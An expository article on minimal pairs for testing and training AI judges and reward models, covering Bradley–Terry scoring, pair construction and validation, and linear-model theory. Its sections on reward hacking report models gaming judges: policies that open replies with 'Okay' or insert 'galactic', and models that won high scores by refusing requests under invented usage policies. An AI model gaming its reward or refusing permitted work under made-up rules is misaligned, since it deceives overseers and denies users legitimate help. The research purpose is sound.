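# Minimal pairs for training and auditing AI judges

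## AI judges and near-identical pairs

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares other models' outputs, or decides whether to accept them. A minimal pair is two outputs for the same prompt that differ in only one chosen respect, usually a flaw that only one of them has. Researchers show such pairs to a judge to find out what affects its verdicts, and add them to a judge's training data in the hope of improving it. A judge's mistakes matter because they carry over to leaderboards that rely on its verdicts and to models that learn from its scores.

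### Uses and kinds of judge

The most visible use of AI judges is scoring benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranks language models with an index of nine evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model does some or all of the grading in five of the nine, which carry 60% of the weight. The judge's task varies a good deal. In HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions, the judge only decides whether a free-form answer matches a reference answer. In GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long professional documents, the judge checks one written criterion at a time and never sees the document. In AA-Briefcase, a simulation of office projects, judges also compare two submissions and pick the one with the better analysis or presentation.

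Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score a sum or a piece of code with unit tests, but no such program exists for advice or fiction, so a judge scores those. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, describes a setup in which the network being trained also grades answers using written rubrics, and is trained in both roles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as other systems with rubric-like criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines, though developers document these practices only in part.

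A third job is checking agents, which are models that carry out a task through many actions in a row. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a judge labels each step of a run with the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the agent got closer to it. In deployment, a judge can also decide which actions go through. Since August 2026, the coding tool Claude Code has, on most plans, defaulted to sending each action through a classifier that blocks risky ones. In a controlled study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid human testers caught 13.6%.

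Judges differ in their inputs and outputs. A pointwise judge rates a single answer against a criterion. A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model gives each answer a number, which developers use to select answers or to train another model. Conventional reward models produce the number directly, while other judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. These categories overlap, since a judge that writes reasons can be pointwise or pairwise, and its verdicts can serve as rewards.

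The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging often depends on how much computation each takes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models mainly with pointwise scores from 0 to 9 because pairwise comparison takes far more computation. Scoring eight answers to a prompt takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28. A pointwise judge also suits an agent's steps, because there is usually only one proposed step to judge.

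### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual recipe for a reward model starts from human comparisons. People see two answers and say which they prefer, and the reward model has to turn those choices into scores. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

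Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the winner. If the annotator in the example chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training shrinks or reverses the gap between the two scores.

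Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy, not a measuring instrument. Many scoring rules can fit the same comparisons, and they may disagree on cases those comparisons don't cover.

### What a preference label leaves out

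When a person compares two answers, the answers usually differ in many ways. One may be more accurate and also longer, better laid out and more polite, but the label records only that the person preferred it.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the ideal score as a weighted sum of such properties. In an invented example, answer A is accurate and long, answer B is inaccurate and short, and each property scores 1 if present and 0 if absent. A judge that puts all its weight on accuracy gives A a lead of 1, as does a judge that puts all its weight on length. Both predict a 73% chance that A is preferred and incur the same penalty in training, but only the first would choose correctly between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one.

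Accuracy is a quality feature, meaning that it affects how good an answer is. Length is a spurious feature if it correlates with good answers in the data but does not make them good. Wang and colleagues argue that conventional reward models tend to rely on spurious features in mathematics, where checking an answer takes reasoning but the amount of detail is easy to see.

More data of the same kind helps separate the effects of different features only if those features appear without each other often enough. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When headings were considered alone, an answer with a lead of one standard deviation in headings had 22.3% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 9.1% when the same statistical model included bold text,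 lists, emoji and code blocks. The figure for lists fell from 16.8% to 6.6%. An answer with headings tends to have the other formatting as well, so even this many votes cannot cleanly separate their effects.

Length is also difficult to adjust for, because a longer answer may be padded or more complete, and statistical adjustment cannot tell which. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for everything they had measured, 36 of 116 models moved by ten ranks or more, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured capability better.

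Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* that pointwise labels also do not show where the line between passing and failing answers lies, because labelled answers to different prompts differ in many ways at once.

A judge asked to write its reasons before its verdict can give wrong reasons and still reach the right verdict. Wang and colleagues compared the critiques of several leading models with human critiques of the same answers, and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. In one of their examples, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge called both answers factually correct and chose the better one for its structure, whereas the human annotator had objected to historical errors in the other answer. A judge choosing between two verdicts will often be right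 by luck, and training that rewards only the verdict also rewards these lucky guesses.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair deals with the ambiguity by leaving the judge little else to go on. Take the prompt "A shop has seven boxes of 12 pens, but 5 pens are missing. How many pens are there?" and three answers to it:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original | Seven boxes of 12 hold 84 pens. Taking away the 5 missing pens leaves 79. |
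| Flawed copy | Seven boxes of 12 hold 84 pens. Taking away the 5 missing pens leaves 77. |
| Reworded copy | With 12 pens in each, seven boxes make 84 pens. Without the 5 missing ones, 79 remain. |

The original and the flawed copy form a flaw pair. The copy has one wrong number, so the verdict should change. That number is a planted flaw, an error someone put in on purpose, so its location and type are known. The original and the reworded copy form a neutral pair. They differ only in phrasing, which does not affect quality here, so the verdict should stay the same. The same answers can be used to test a pointwise judge, which judges one answer at a time. It should accept the original and the reworded copy and reject the flawed one.

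Anything the original and the flawed copy share, such as length, layout and tone, cancels out in the weighted sum. A judge that scores only length gives them equal scores, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 50% chance of preferring the original. If the original scores higher, the difference must come from the changed number. It could still come from some quirk of the number 77 rather than the arithmetic, which is one reason to use many pairs.

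Neutral pairs help testers catch a judge whose scores depend too much on phrasing. Suppose a reward model gives the original 2.0, the flawed copy 1.9 and the reworded copy 1.2 (the numbers are invented). The formula gives the original a 52% chance of beating the flawed copy and a 69% chance of beating the reworded one. A tester who only counted correct rankings on flaw pairs would pass this judge. Yet rewording changes the score eight times as much as a wrong answer does, so a model trained on these scores would gain much more from using the preferred phrasing than from answering correctly.

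Minimal pairs are older than AI judges. Linguists use the words "pat" and "bat", which differ in one sound and in meaning, to show that English treats *p* and *b* as distinct sounds. In mutation testing, software engineers make a small deliberate change to a program, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, and then run the program's tests. If every test still passes, the tests may be incomplete. With AI judges, the judge takes the place of the tests. Researchers working on text classifiers had already used such edits for testing, in the contrast sets of *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), and for training, where the method is called counterfactual data augmentation.

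### Reward hacking

A judge with odd preferences does limited harm when it grades answers that weren't tailored to it. The harm grows when another model's answers are optimized for a high score. This can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score a judge gives without improving the quality it should measure, or while making that quality worse. Best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, can apply mild optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning applies much stronger pressure because each round of training builds on whatever scored well in the last.

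In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, with rewards from a Bradley–Terry model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the language model's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then about 60% of its replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

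A single reply that opens with "Okay" does no harm. The reward model presumably scored such replies slightly higher, by too little to notice in ordinary use, and training amplified this bias into a habit. A neutral pair, with and without the opening word, could have exposed such a bias in advance if someone had thought to write one.

### Three claims about minimal pairs

The case for minimal pairs combines three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is the diagnostic claim that pairs reveal what a judge responds to, which an audit can test by recording how verdicts change with each edit. Gardner and colleagues warned that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near a given example but cannot confirm that it is right, and the same limit applies here. A judge that accepts the wrong answer "77 pens" has a defect, but one that rejects it may still miss a wrong unit or a forgotten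 condition. It may also do worse on the errors that models make unprompted than on those an editor plants.

A bolder claim is that training on pairs generalises to new flaws. The supporting argument, given by Zangooei and colleagues, is that holding everything else fixed makes the training signal fall on the feature that decides the label. But a judge that has seen hundreds of altered numbers may have learned to check numbers or recognise traces of editing, and neither skill helps with a false citation. Testing the claim requires kinds of flaws that were absent from the training pairs, as well as ordinary, unedited answers.

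The last claim is that training on pairs makes a judge harder to hack. Good results on a fixed test do not establish this, because when a judge is used to train a model, the model's outputs shift towards whatever the judge overrates. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, but this did not prevent reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between tests and training. They trained smaller judges, some with written reasoning and some without, to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard. On a fixed test set, the two kinds of judge differed much less after learning to imitate it than before. But when models were trained against the judges without reasoning, their scores from their judge rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, the usual pattern of reward hacking.

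Models trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from both by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note that called the refusal appropriate. A small Llama model using this method won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Testing the hacking claim therefore requires a model optimised against the pair-trained judge and a measure of quality that the same trick does not inflate.

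## How the pairs are made and checked

Each of these claims depends on pairs whose members differ in only one respect. If an edit fails to introduce an error, the test penalises a judge for correctly accepting both versions. An edit that introduces an error but also shortens the answer lets a judge pass simply by preferring longer answers.

### From source answer to finished pair

Each pair is built from a source answer. For a flaw pair, that answer should be good, because any error in it ends up in both versions, and a judge could then rightly reject both. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested systems that write peer reviews, using pairs built only from papers that major AI conferences had accepted. Acceptance does not guarantee sound reasoning, so they relied on averaging over 133 papers to even out the exceptions.

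The next step is to choose a type of flaw. Dycke and Gurevych chose breaks in a paper's logic, which a reviewer can detect without knowing the rest of the field. A language model listed each paper's findings, the conclusions that supported them and the results that supported those conclusions, and then broke one of the links between them. It might turn a correlation into a causal claim, add a result that the experiments never produced, or weaken a number until the conclusion no longer followed. In one paper, it changed a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

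The edit then has to change the claim everywhere it appears. If the results table has the new number and the abstract still has the old one, the paper contains a contradiction as well as a wrong result, and the contradiction may be easier to spot. The flawed papers in this dataset needed 2.6 separate edits each, on average.

Dycke and Gurevych also made neutral copies by switching sentences between active and passive voice, switching between British and American spelling, adding small language errors, or moving tables and captions. These edits changed a comparable amount of text, which matters because almost any change to the input can shift a model's output a little, and the neutral copies measure that shift. The copies are neutral only for soundness, because a judge of presentation could fairly mark a paper down for language errors.

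The next step is to check whether each edit really changed the label and whether it changed anything else. Three postgraduate researchers examined 92 of the flawed papers. They judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. So roughly one label in ten was doubtful, and one edit in five changed more than it should have. These figures are themselves uncertain because the researchers often disagreed about soundness, with an agreement of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some edits only inserted the word "significant", which may or may not be a statistical claim.

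The last step is to balance the order of presentation. If the flawed copy always comes second, a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score, and a judge in training can learn to do that. Testers can show every pair in both orders or randomise the order. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study that uses edited answers to find what reward models favour, swapped the two answers at random before asking a language model which one better matched a description.

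### Edits by hand, by rule and by language model

People can make almost any edit, but they are slow and tend to reuse the same kinds of edits. *CORE* (2022), a study of edits that flip the logical relation between two sentences, found that human editors often rely on negations and antonyms. They did so less when they had relevant sentences retrieved from other texts. Relying on the same edits is one source of the editing traces that a judge can learn in training.

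Rule-based edits are the most exact. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, used a program to plant bugs in 400 short Python functions, for example by reversing a comparison or shifting the bounds of a list slice. They kept a bug only if the function then failed its original tests. The failed tests confirm that the label changed, and the rule guarantees that the rest of the function stayed the same. In half the functions, changing a single token (a symbol or word of code) fixes the bug. Zhu and colleagues preferred this method to having a language model write the bugs because it let them control each bug's type and location and know the smallest possible repair in advance.

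Pairs made by rules cover a narrow range of errors, and a model can learn to handle those errors without learning the general skill. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to imitate correct repairs. It fixed 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of bug, but only 45.8% of those with 20 kinds it had not seen. The training method also mattered, since with reinforcement learning on the same kinds of bug, the figures were 80.2% and 78.2%. The model was trained to repair code, not to judge it.

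Fixed rules can also make few edits safely in ordinary prose. In the mathematics problems used in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), an irrelevant opinion has a sentence to itself, so a program can replace or delete it exactly. Changing a person's gender in a text about their occupation is harder, because it affects pronouns, titles, first names and even email addresses. For that task the researchers used Claude Opus, telling it to leave everything else unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and allowing it to declare an edit infeasible. Claude Sonnet then checked each rewrite, and the researchers discarded those that failed.

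Language models can make edits of this kind in bulk, but early ones often failed to change the label. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared hand edits with automated ones for training detectors of sexism and hate speech. Given the sentence "I do not like female engineering teachers", Polyjuice, an editing model based on GPT-2, replaced "engineering" with "managers", which left the sexism in place. ChatGPT produced a sentence about having no preference between female and male teachers, which removed the sexism but rewrote much of the sentence. Sen and colleagues concluded that people still needed to check the labels. Later models flip labels more reliably, as the 90.2% in Dycke and Gurevych's study suggests. The more persistent problem is that models change too much, as ChatGPT did here.

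### Why rewrites change more than they should

A model that rewrites an answer usually generates the whole text again, so its habits also affect the sentences that don't need editing. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it had been asked to change. If the original has typos and the rewrite does not, a reward model may score the rewrite higher for its spelling.

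Zhu and colleagues measured the same tendency in code by asking leading language models to repair their buggy functions. They counted the tokens each model changed, as a share of the function's length, and subtracted the share that the smallest repair would have changed. The excess averaged 19.5 percentage points, and fell to 13.1 when the models were asked to keep as much of the original code as possible. For one bug that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them to guard against problems that the tests did not check for. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra changes to the models' default of writing robust code, which is a sensible goal in most programming but the wrong one when a repair should change as little as possible.

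The size of the edits depends heavily on the editor. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) had language models edit an input until their own decision about it changed. On one dataset, three models succeeded at similar rates, between 89% and 100%, but the average size of their edits ranged from 14 to 61 on a normalised scale.

One remedy is to measure how much rewording alone affects the verdict. *Compared to What?* (2026) pairs each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same number of tokens but not the meaning. GPT-5.2 writes the paraphrase and gets up to 50 attempts to match the number of token changes. With a text of 58 tokens, it matched a one-token edit on the first attempt. For an edit that took 222 token changes, the closest acceptable paraphrase had only 142. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the edit's effect look larger than it is, so this control works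 best for small edits.

### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) handles the unwanted changes differently. It estimates how much an attribute of an answer, such as a positive tone, raises or lowers a reward model's score. Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer so that it gains or loses the attribute, then rewrite the result to restore the attribute's original value. They compare these two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing the first with the original answer, because both rewrites should have the language model's corrected typos and tidy formatting.

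Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the attribute. For each answer, the estimator takes a difference d:

- If y has the attribute, d = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).
- If y lacks the attribute, d = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

In both cases d is the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it. The estimated effect is the average of d over all the answers.

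Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The attribute they chose, whether a review starts with a vowel, should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. Two of their examples show the result.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

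Comparing originals with single rewrites gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second. The average is −1.0, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. Replacing the originals with double rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, which average −0.05. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

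The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average assumes that the editor's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Flaw pairs may violate the first assumption, because a model told to remove an error may well correct others too, which it is unlikely to do when told to add one.

The second rewrite does not restore the original, either. To make the second review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and when it changed the opening back, it still described her as an ex. In a test of tone, the original answer was a request to clarify what "task rabbit" meant, but both the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite were explanations of the service. Comparing the two rewrites therefore measures the effect of tone on an explanation that was not in the original.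 RATE suits audits that average over many answers, but it does not ensure that any single pair is clean, as a training set requires.

### Five checks on a planted error

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) plant the error one step earlier, in the source passages that a model uses to write its answer. A language model picks a claim that the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that supports it. For a question about how the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut affected league attendance, the model changed a 48% rise to 35%. Other models then answer from the altered passages, and judges check those answers against the original passages. Nobody edits the answers themselves, so they contain no traces of editing, but the testers still know what error to look for.

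Each altered set of passages has to pass five gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Type validity | The new value fits the grammar and is the same kind of thing as the old one. |
| Answer causality | A faithful answer to the question would change. |
| Global consistency | Every rewritten passage supports the new claim and none still supports the old one. |
| No leakage | The old value has gone, along with any detail that would reveal it. |
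| Contradiction | The original passages support the old claim and contradict the new one. |

Of 300 alterations, 275 (91.7%) passed all five gates. All 46 changes to a stated cause passed, compared with 56 of 64 changes to a number and nine of 12 changes to a location. One failure involved a question about the benefits and risks of Ethereum 2.0 for long-term investors. The model had changed the number of Ethereum's 19 upgrades said to have had a notable effect on the price from two to 17. This failed the gates for type validity, answer causality and leakage. The answer causality failure is the easiest to understand, since a good answer about benefits and risks need not mention the number.

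Selvam and Ghosh selected the 300 from alterations that three different models had proposed, so the pass rate is flattering and does not show how often a first attempt succeeds. A language model applied the gates, with help from a program that searched for leftover text.

Passing the gates does not guarantee a flawed answer. Just under half of the 897 answers adopted the false claim. The rest included refusals, answers that gave both the true and the false version, and answers that didn't mention the claim. Selvam and Ghosh therefore had another model label whether each answer contained the planted error.

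An answer without the planted error may still contain a different one, so a tester who knows only about the planted error can count a correct verdict as a mistake. A human reviewer examined 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that supposedly avoided the error, and found no false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found another real mistake, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. The cases were not a random sample and only one person reviewed them, so the figures do not give a general false-alarm rate.

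### Language models as checkers

People are too slow to check thousands of pairs, so language models often do it. A study by He and colleagues used two models to rate edits that added a behaviour to an answer or removed it. The study compared a direct instruction to make the edit with a guided method, in which a model first quotes the phrases that show the behaviour and then edits around them. Random edits served as a baseline. The scores come from 50 pairs of answers and run from 1 to 10, where 10 means a minimal edit that successfully adds or removes the behaviour.

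| Editing method | Rated by | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Direct | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Random | GPT-5-mini | 3.17 | 1.82 |
| Guided | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Direct | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Random | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.33 | 4.21 |

Guidance helped mainly with removal, where the editor has to find everything that shows the behaviour. The guided method also drops behaviours that do not clearly distinguish the two answers, which may explain part of the gain.

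The high scores deserve some caution, because GPT-5-mini rated its own edits and GPT-4.1-mini comes from the same company. Such ratings can hide unrequested changes. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the editor was asked to add an invitation to specify which type of wave the user meant. It did so, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The reward rose from −4.156 to −1.688, and nobody can tell from this pair how much of the rise came from the deletion.

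Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared language models with people as checkers of grammatical minimal pairs, in which one sentence is supposed to be acceptable and the other not. They used 348 pairs from BLiMP, an English set, with about 20 human verdicts each, and 1,693 pairs from QFrBLiMP, a Quebec French set, with verdicts from 12 native speakers. Three language models checked the same pairs, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence without seeing the other in the same request.

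On the English pairs, the models that chose between sentences agreed with the human majority 94–95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose intended label people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Their agreement was high anyway because people rejected the labels of only 19 of the 348 pairs, so a checker that approved every pair would also have agreed about 95% of the time. Rating the sentences separately caught more bad labels but also flagged many good pairs.

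Language models tend to score lower on the good pairs that a checker flags than on those it accepts. Tang and Qu gave both sets to ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and counted a pair as correct if the model assigned the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Their main filter used Gemini 3.8 Flash's ratings. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the filter had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting all flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random.

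In Quebec French, the filter removed 426 pairs, but people rejected the labels of only 85 of them. It also kept 27 pairs whose labels people rejected. In one of the good pairs it removed, 92% of native speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" in a sentence about a painter's materials, but all the checkers and eight of the ten models under test disagreed.

Some of the gap exists because pairs that draw any disagreement tend to be hard. Pairs that a single native speaker flagged were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points, but the gap was larger for every model checker. Tang and Qu suggest that checkers and tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, though they cannot confirm this from their data. When they repeated the study in Dutch with the same filter, the gap was 13.4 points. Filtering barely changed the models' ranking, so it mostly distorted their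 absolute scores.

The same thing could easily happen with pairs made for judges. Suppose a language model discards every flaw pair in which it cannot find the flaw. If the judge being tested is a similar model, the discarded pairs will include many that the judge would have failed. The audit then makes the judge look better than it is, and a training set filtered this way loses some of its most useful examples. Zangooei and colleagues' training method, for example, includes a check of its edited answers.

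The effect may be smaller for planted errors, however, because a calculation or a unit test can settle whether many of them are really errors, whereas the label of a grammatical pair rests on native speakers' intuitions. A checker can also see the original and the intended change, which the judge cannot, but this extra information may not help much. When Tang and Qu showed their checkers the intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it, the gap on the English and French pairs was still between 14.2 and 18.9 points. Their models were also small, and their test compared sentence probabilities instead of asking for verdicts, so the size of the effect on judges is unknown. The risk is probably greatest for flaws in reasoning or tone, which no program can confirm.

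A simple precaution is to keep the rejected pairs and run the analysis with and without them. Selvam and Ghosh did this with their 25 failures, and their main result barely changed. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human reviewers instead of deleting them. For the Quebec French set, this would have meant reviewing a quarter of the pairs, and it would still have missed the 27 bad labels that the filter accepted.

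## What mathematical models predict about training on pairs

Even perfectly clean pairs help a judge only if training on them changes the right things. The easiest way to work out what changes is to treat the judge as a linear model, which scores an answer with a weighted sum of a few features. Real judges are neural networks that must first learn to recognise features such as correctness, so results about linear models are only predictions about real judges.

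### An example with two features

Take a reward model with two features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

r = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length

Suppose that every correct answer in the training data is long, every incorrect answer is short, and people choose the correct answer 88% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 88% corresponds to a score difference of 2, which is the log-odds of the choice. The data therefore require only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. Three judges that meet this requirement make very different predictions about other comparisons:

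| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Correct and long beats incorrect and short | Correct beats incorrect, same length | Long beats short, both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 50% | 88% |

More comparisons of the original kind would not distinguish between these judges. Training that starts with both weights at zero ends at (1, 1), because each comparison changes both weights by the same amount.

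A flaw pair has a correct and an incorrect answer of the same length. If people choose the correct one 88% of the time, w₁ must be 2. A neutral pair has two correct answers of different lengths. If people's choices split evenly, w₂ must be 0. Only (2, 0) fits both results. Either pair alone would have been enough here, because the ordinary comparisons already fix the sum of the weights.

The ordinary data in the example lacked positivity, which in causal inference means that every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing. The data had no long incorrect answers, and a flaw pair can supply one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) includes positivity among the assumptions that let researchers draw causal conclusions from observed preferences, and questions whether typical preference data satisfy them.

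### Why length gains weight in the first place

Ordinary data are rarely this extreme, since some short answers are correct. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a spurious feature can still gain weight, even with unlimited data. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or the spurious feature may be correlated with a quality feature and so gain some of its predictive value.

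Correlation does not always have this effect, though. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) studied a model in which a hidden cause influences both a quality feature and a spurious one, but only the quality feature affects the label. For instance, careful writers might produce longer and more accurate answers. A linear regression gives length no weight if its measure of accuracy is exact. If the measure is noisy, the regression gives length some weight, because length is a second clue to how careful the writer was, and so to how accurate the answer is.

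The size of this effect depends on the variance of the noise, v. When every other constant in Kaushik and colleagues' formula equals 1, the weight on accuracy is 3/(3 + 2v) and the weight on length is v/(3 + 2v).

| Noise in measuring accuracy | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v = 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| v very large | close to 0 | close to 0.5 |

This probably describes many judges, since accuracy is harder to check than length. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that when a network learns from limited data, its imperfect representations act like measurement noise.

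Editing an answer to change its accuracy breaks the link between accuracy and the hidden cause. Length then carries no information about accuracy, so its weight falls to zero even if the judge still measures accuracy badly. In the example with v = 1, the weight on measured accuracy becomes 0.67 and the weight on length becomes 0. On ordinary data, the two features together explain 47% of the variation in labels, and the noisy estimate of accuracy alone explains 44%. A judge trained on edits would therefore predict these labels slightly less well, but it would not depend on length.

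Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative, but they tested one of its consequences on film reviews. Human editors had reversed the sentiment of each review with as few changes as possible, which identified the words that carried the sentiment. The researchers replaced those words in the training reviews with random ones and trained a simple classifier on the altered reviews. Its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on other film reviews and by 28.7 points on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they replaced all the other words, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 points on Yelp. This fits the prediction that noise in the quality feature makes a model depend more on clues that do not transfer. The pattern did not hold when an automatic method, instead of human editors, chose the important words.

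### How neutral pairs change the weights

Moya and colleagues worked out what a neutral pair does during training. They studied direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on comparisons and uses the same logistic formula as a Bradley–Terry reward model. They label each neutral pair as a tie, so that each answer wins half the time. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by m, and the answers differ by d in a spurious feature, training pushes that feature's weight towards indifference with a strength of

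½ × tanh(m/2) × d

leaving out a constant. The quality features are identical in both answers, so the pair does not push on their weights at all.

In the two-feature example, when the two answers in a neutral pair differ in length by 1, a judge with weights (1, 1) scores the longer answer 1 point higher, and the push on the length weight is 0.23. With weights (0, 2) the push is 0.38. With (2, 0) it is zero, as it is for any neutral pair the judge already scores as a tie.

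Moya and colleagues therefore propose training on the neutral pairs with the largest score differences. They tried this with a small Llama model that recommended one of two hotels from generated profiles. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, were correlated with better hotels in training and with worse hotels in the test. The model was right 92.1% of the time after training with 500 neutral pairs chosen this way, compared with 74.6% after training with 500 pairs chosen at random.

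A neutral pair can also hurt when there are several spurious features, because reducing the weight on one can lead training to increase the weight on another. In simulations with linear models, the theory correctly predicted whether a pair would help or hurt in 99.8% of cases. The hotel profiles and simulated data allowed irrelevant features to be changed without altering relevant ones, but Moya and colleagues leave open how to do this reliably with natural text.

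Length is particularly difficult to change on its own, because cutting an answer in half usually removes some of its content. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid such edits by penalising a reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between short and long answers. They point out that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a judge to ignore length. A judge could add points for length in some answers and subtract them in others, leaving the overall distributions the same. The penalty can also be too strict when length and quality are correlated. In the two-feature example, it would penalise even the ideal weights (2, 0), since all the long answers are correct and deserve higher scores. A neutral pair avoids this problem because its two answers are equally good.

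### When edits cover only part of quality

Correctness has so far been a single feature, but an answer can be wrong in many ways. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied what happens when edits change only some of the quality features. Their model is a classifier that sees one text at a time, with a label y that is equally likely to be +1 or −1:

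- Quality features follow a normal distribution with mean yμᵣ.
- Spurious features follow a normal distribution with mean yμₛ.

The classifier is linear and learns by least squares from unlimited data. Without edited examples, it puts weight on both kinds of feature, since both predict the label. The spurious features may no longer predict the label in new data.

An ideal edit flips the label, leaves the spurious features unchanged, and shifts the quality features by −2yμᵣ, which moves an example to the typical position of the opposite class. Adding the edited copies to the training data makes each value of the spurious features appear equally often with each label, so these features no longer predict the label. Joshi and He show that the classifier then learns the robust solution, which gives the quality features the right weights and the spurious features zero weight.

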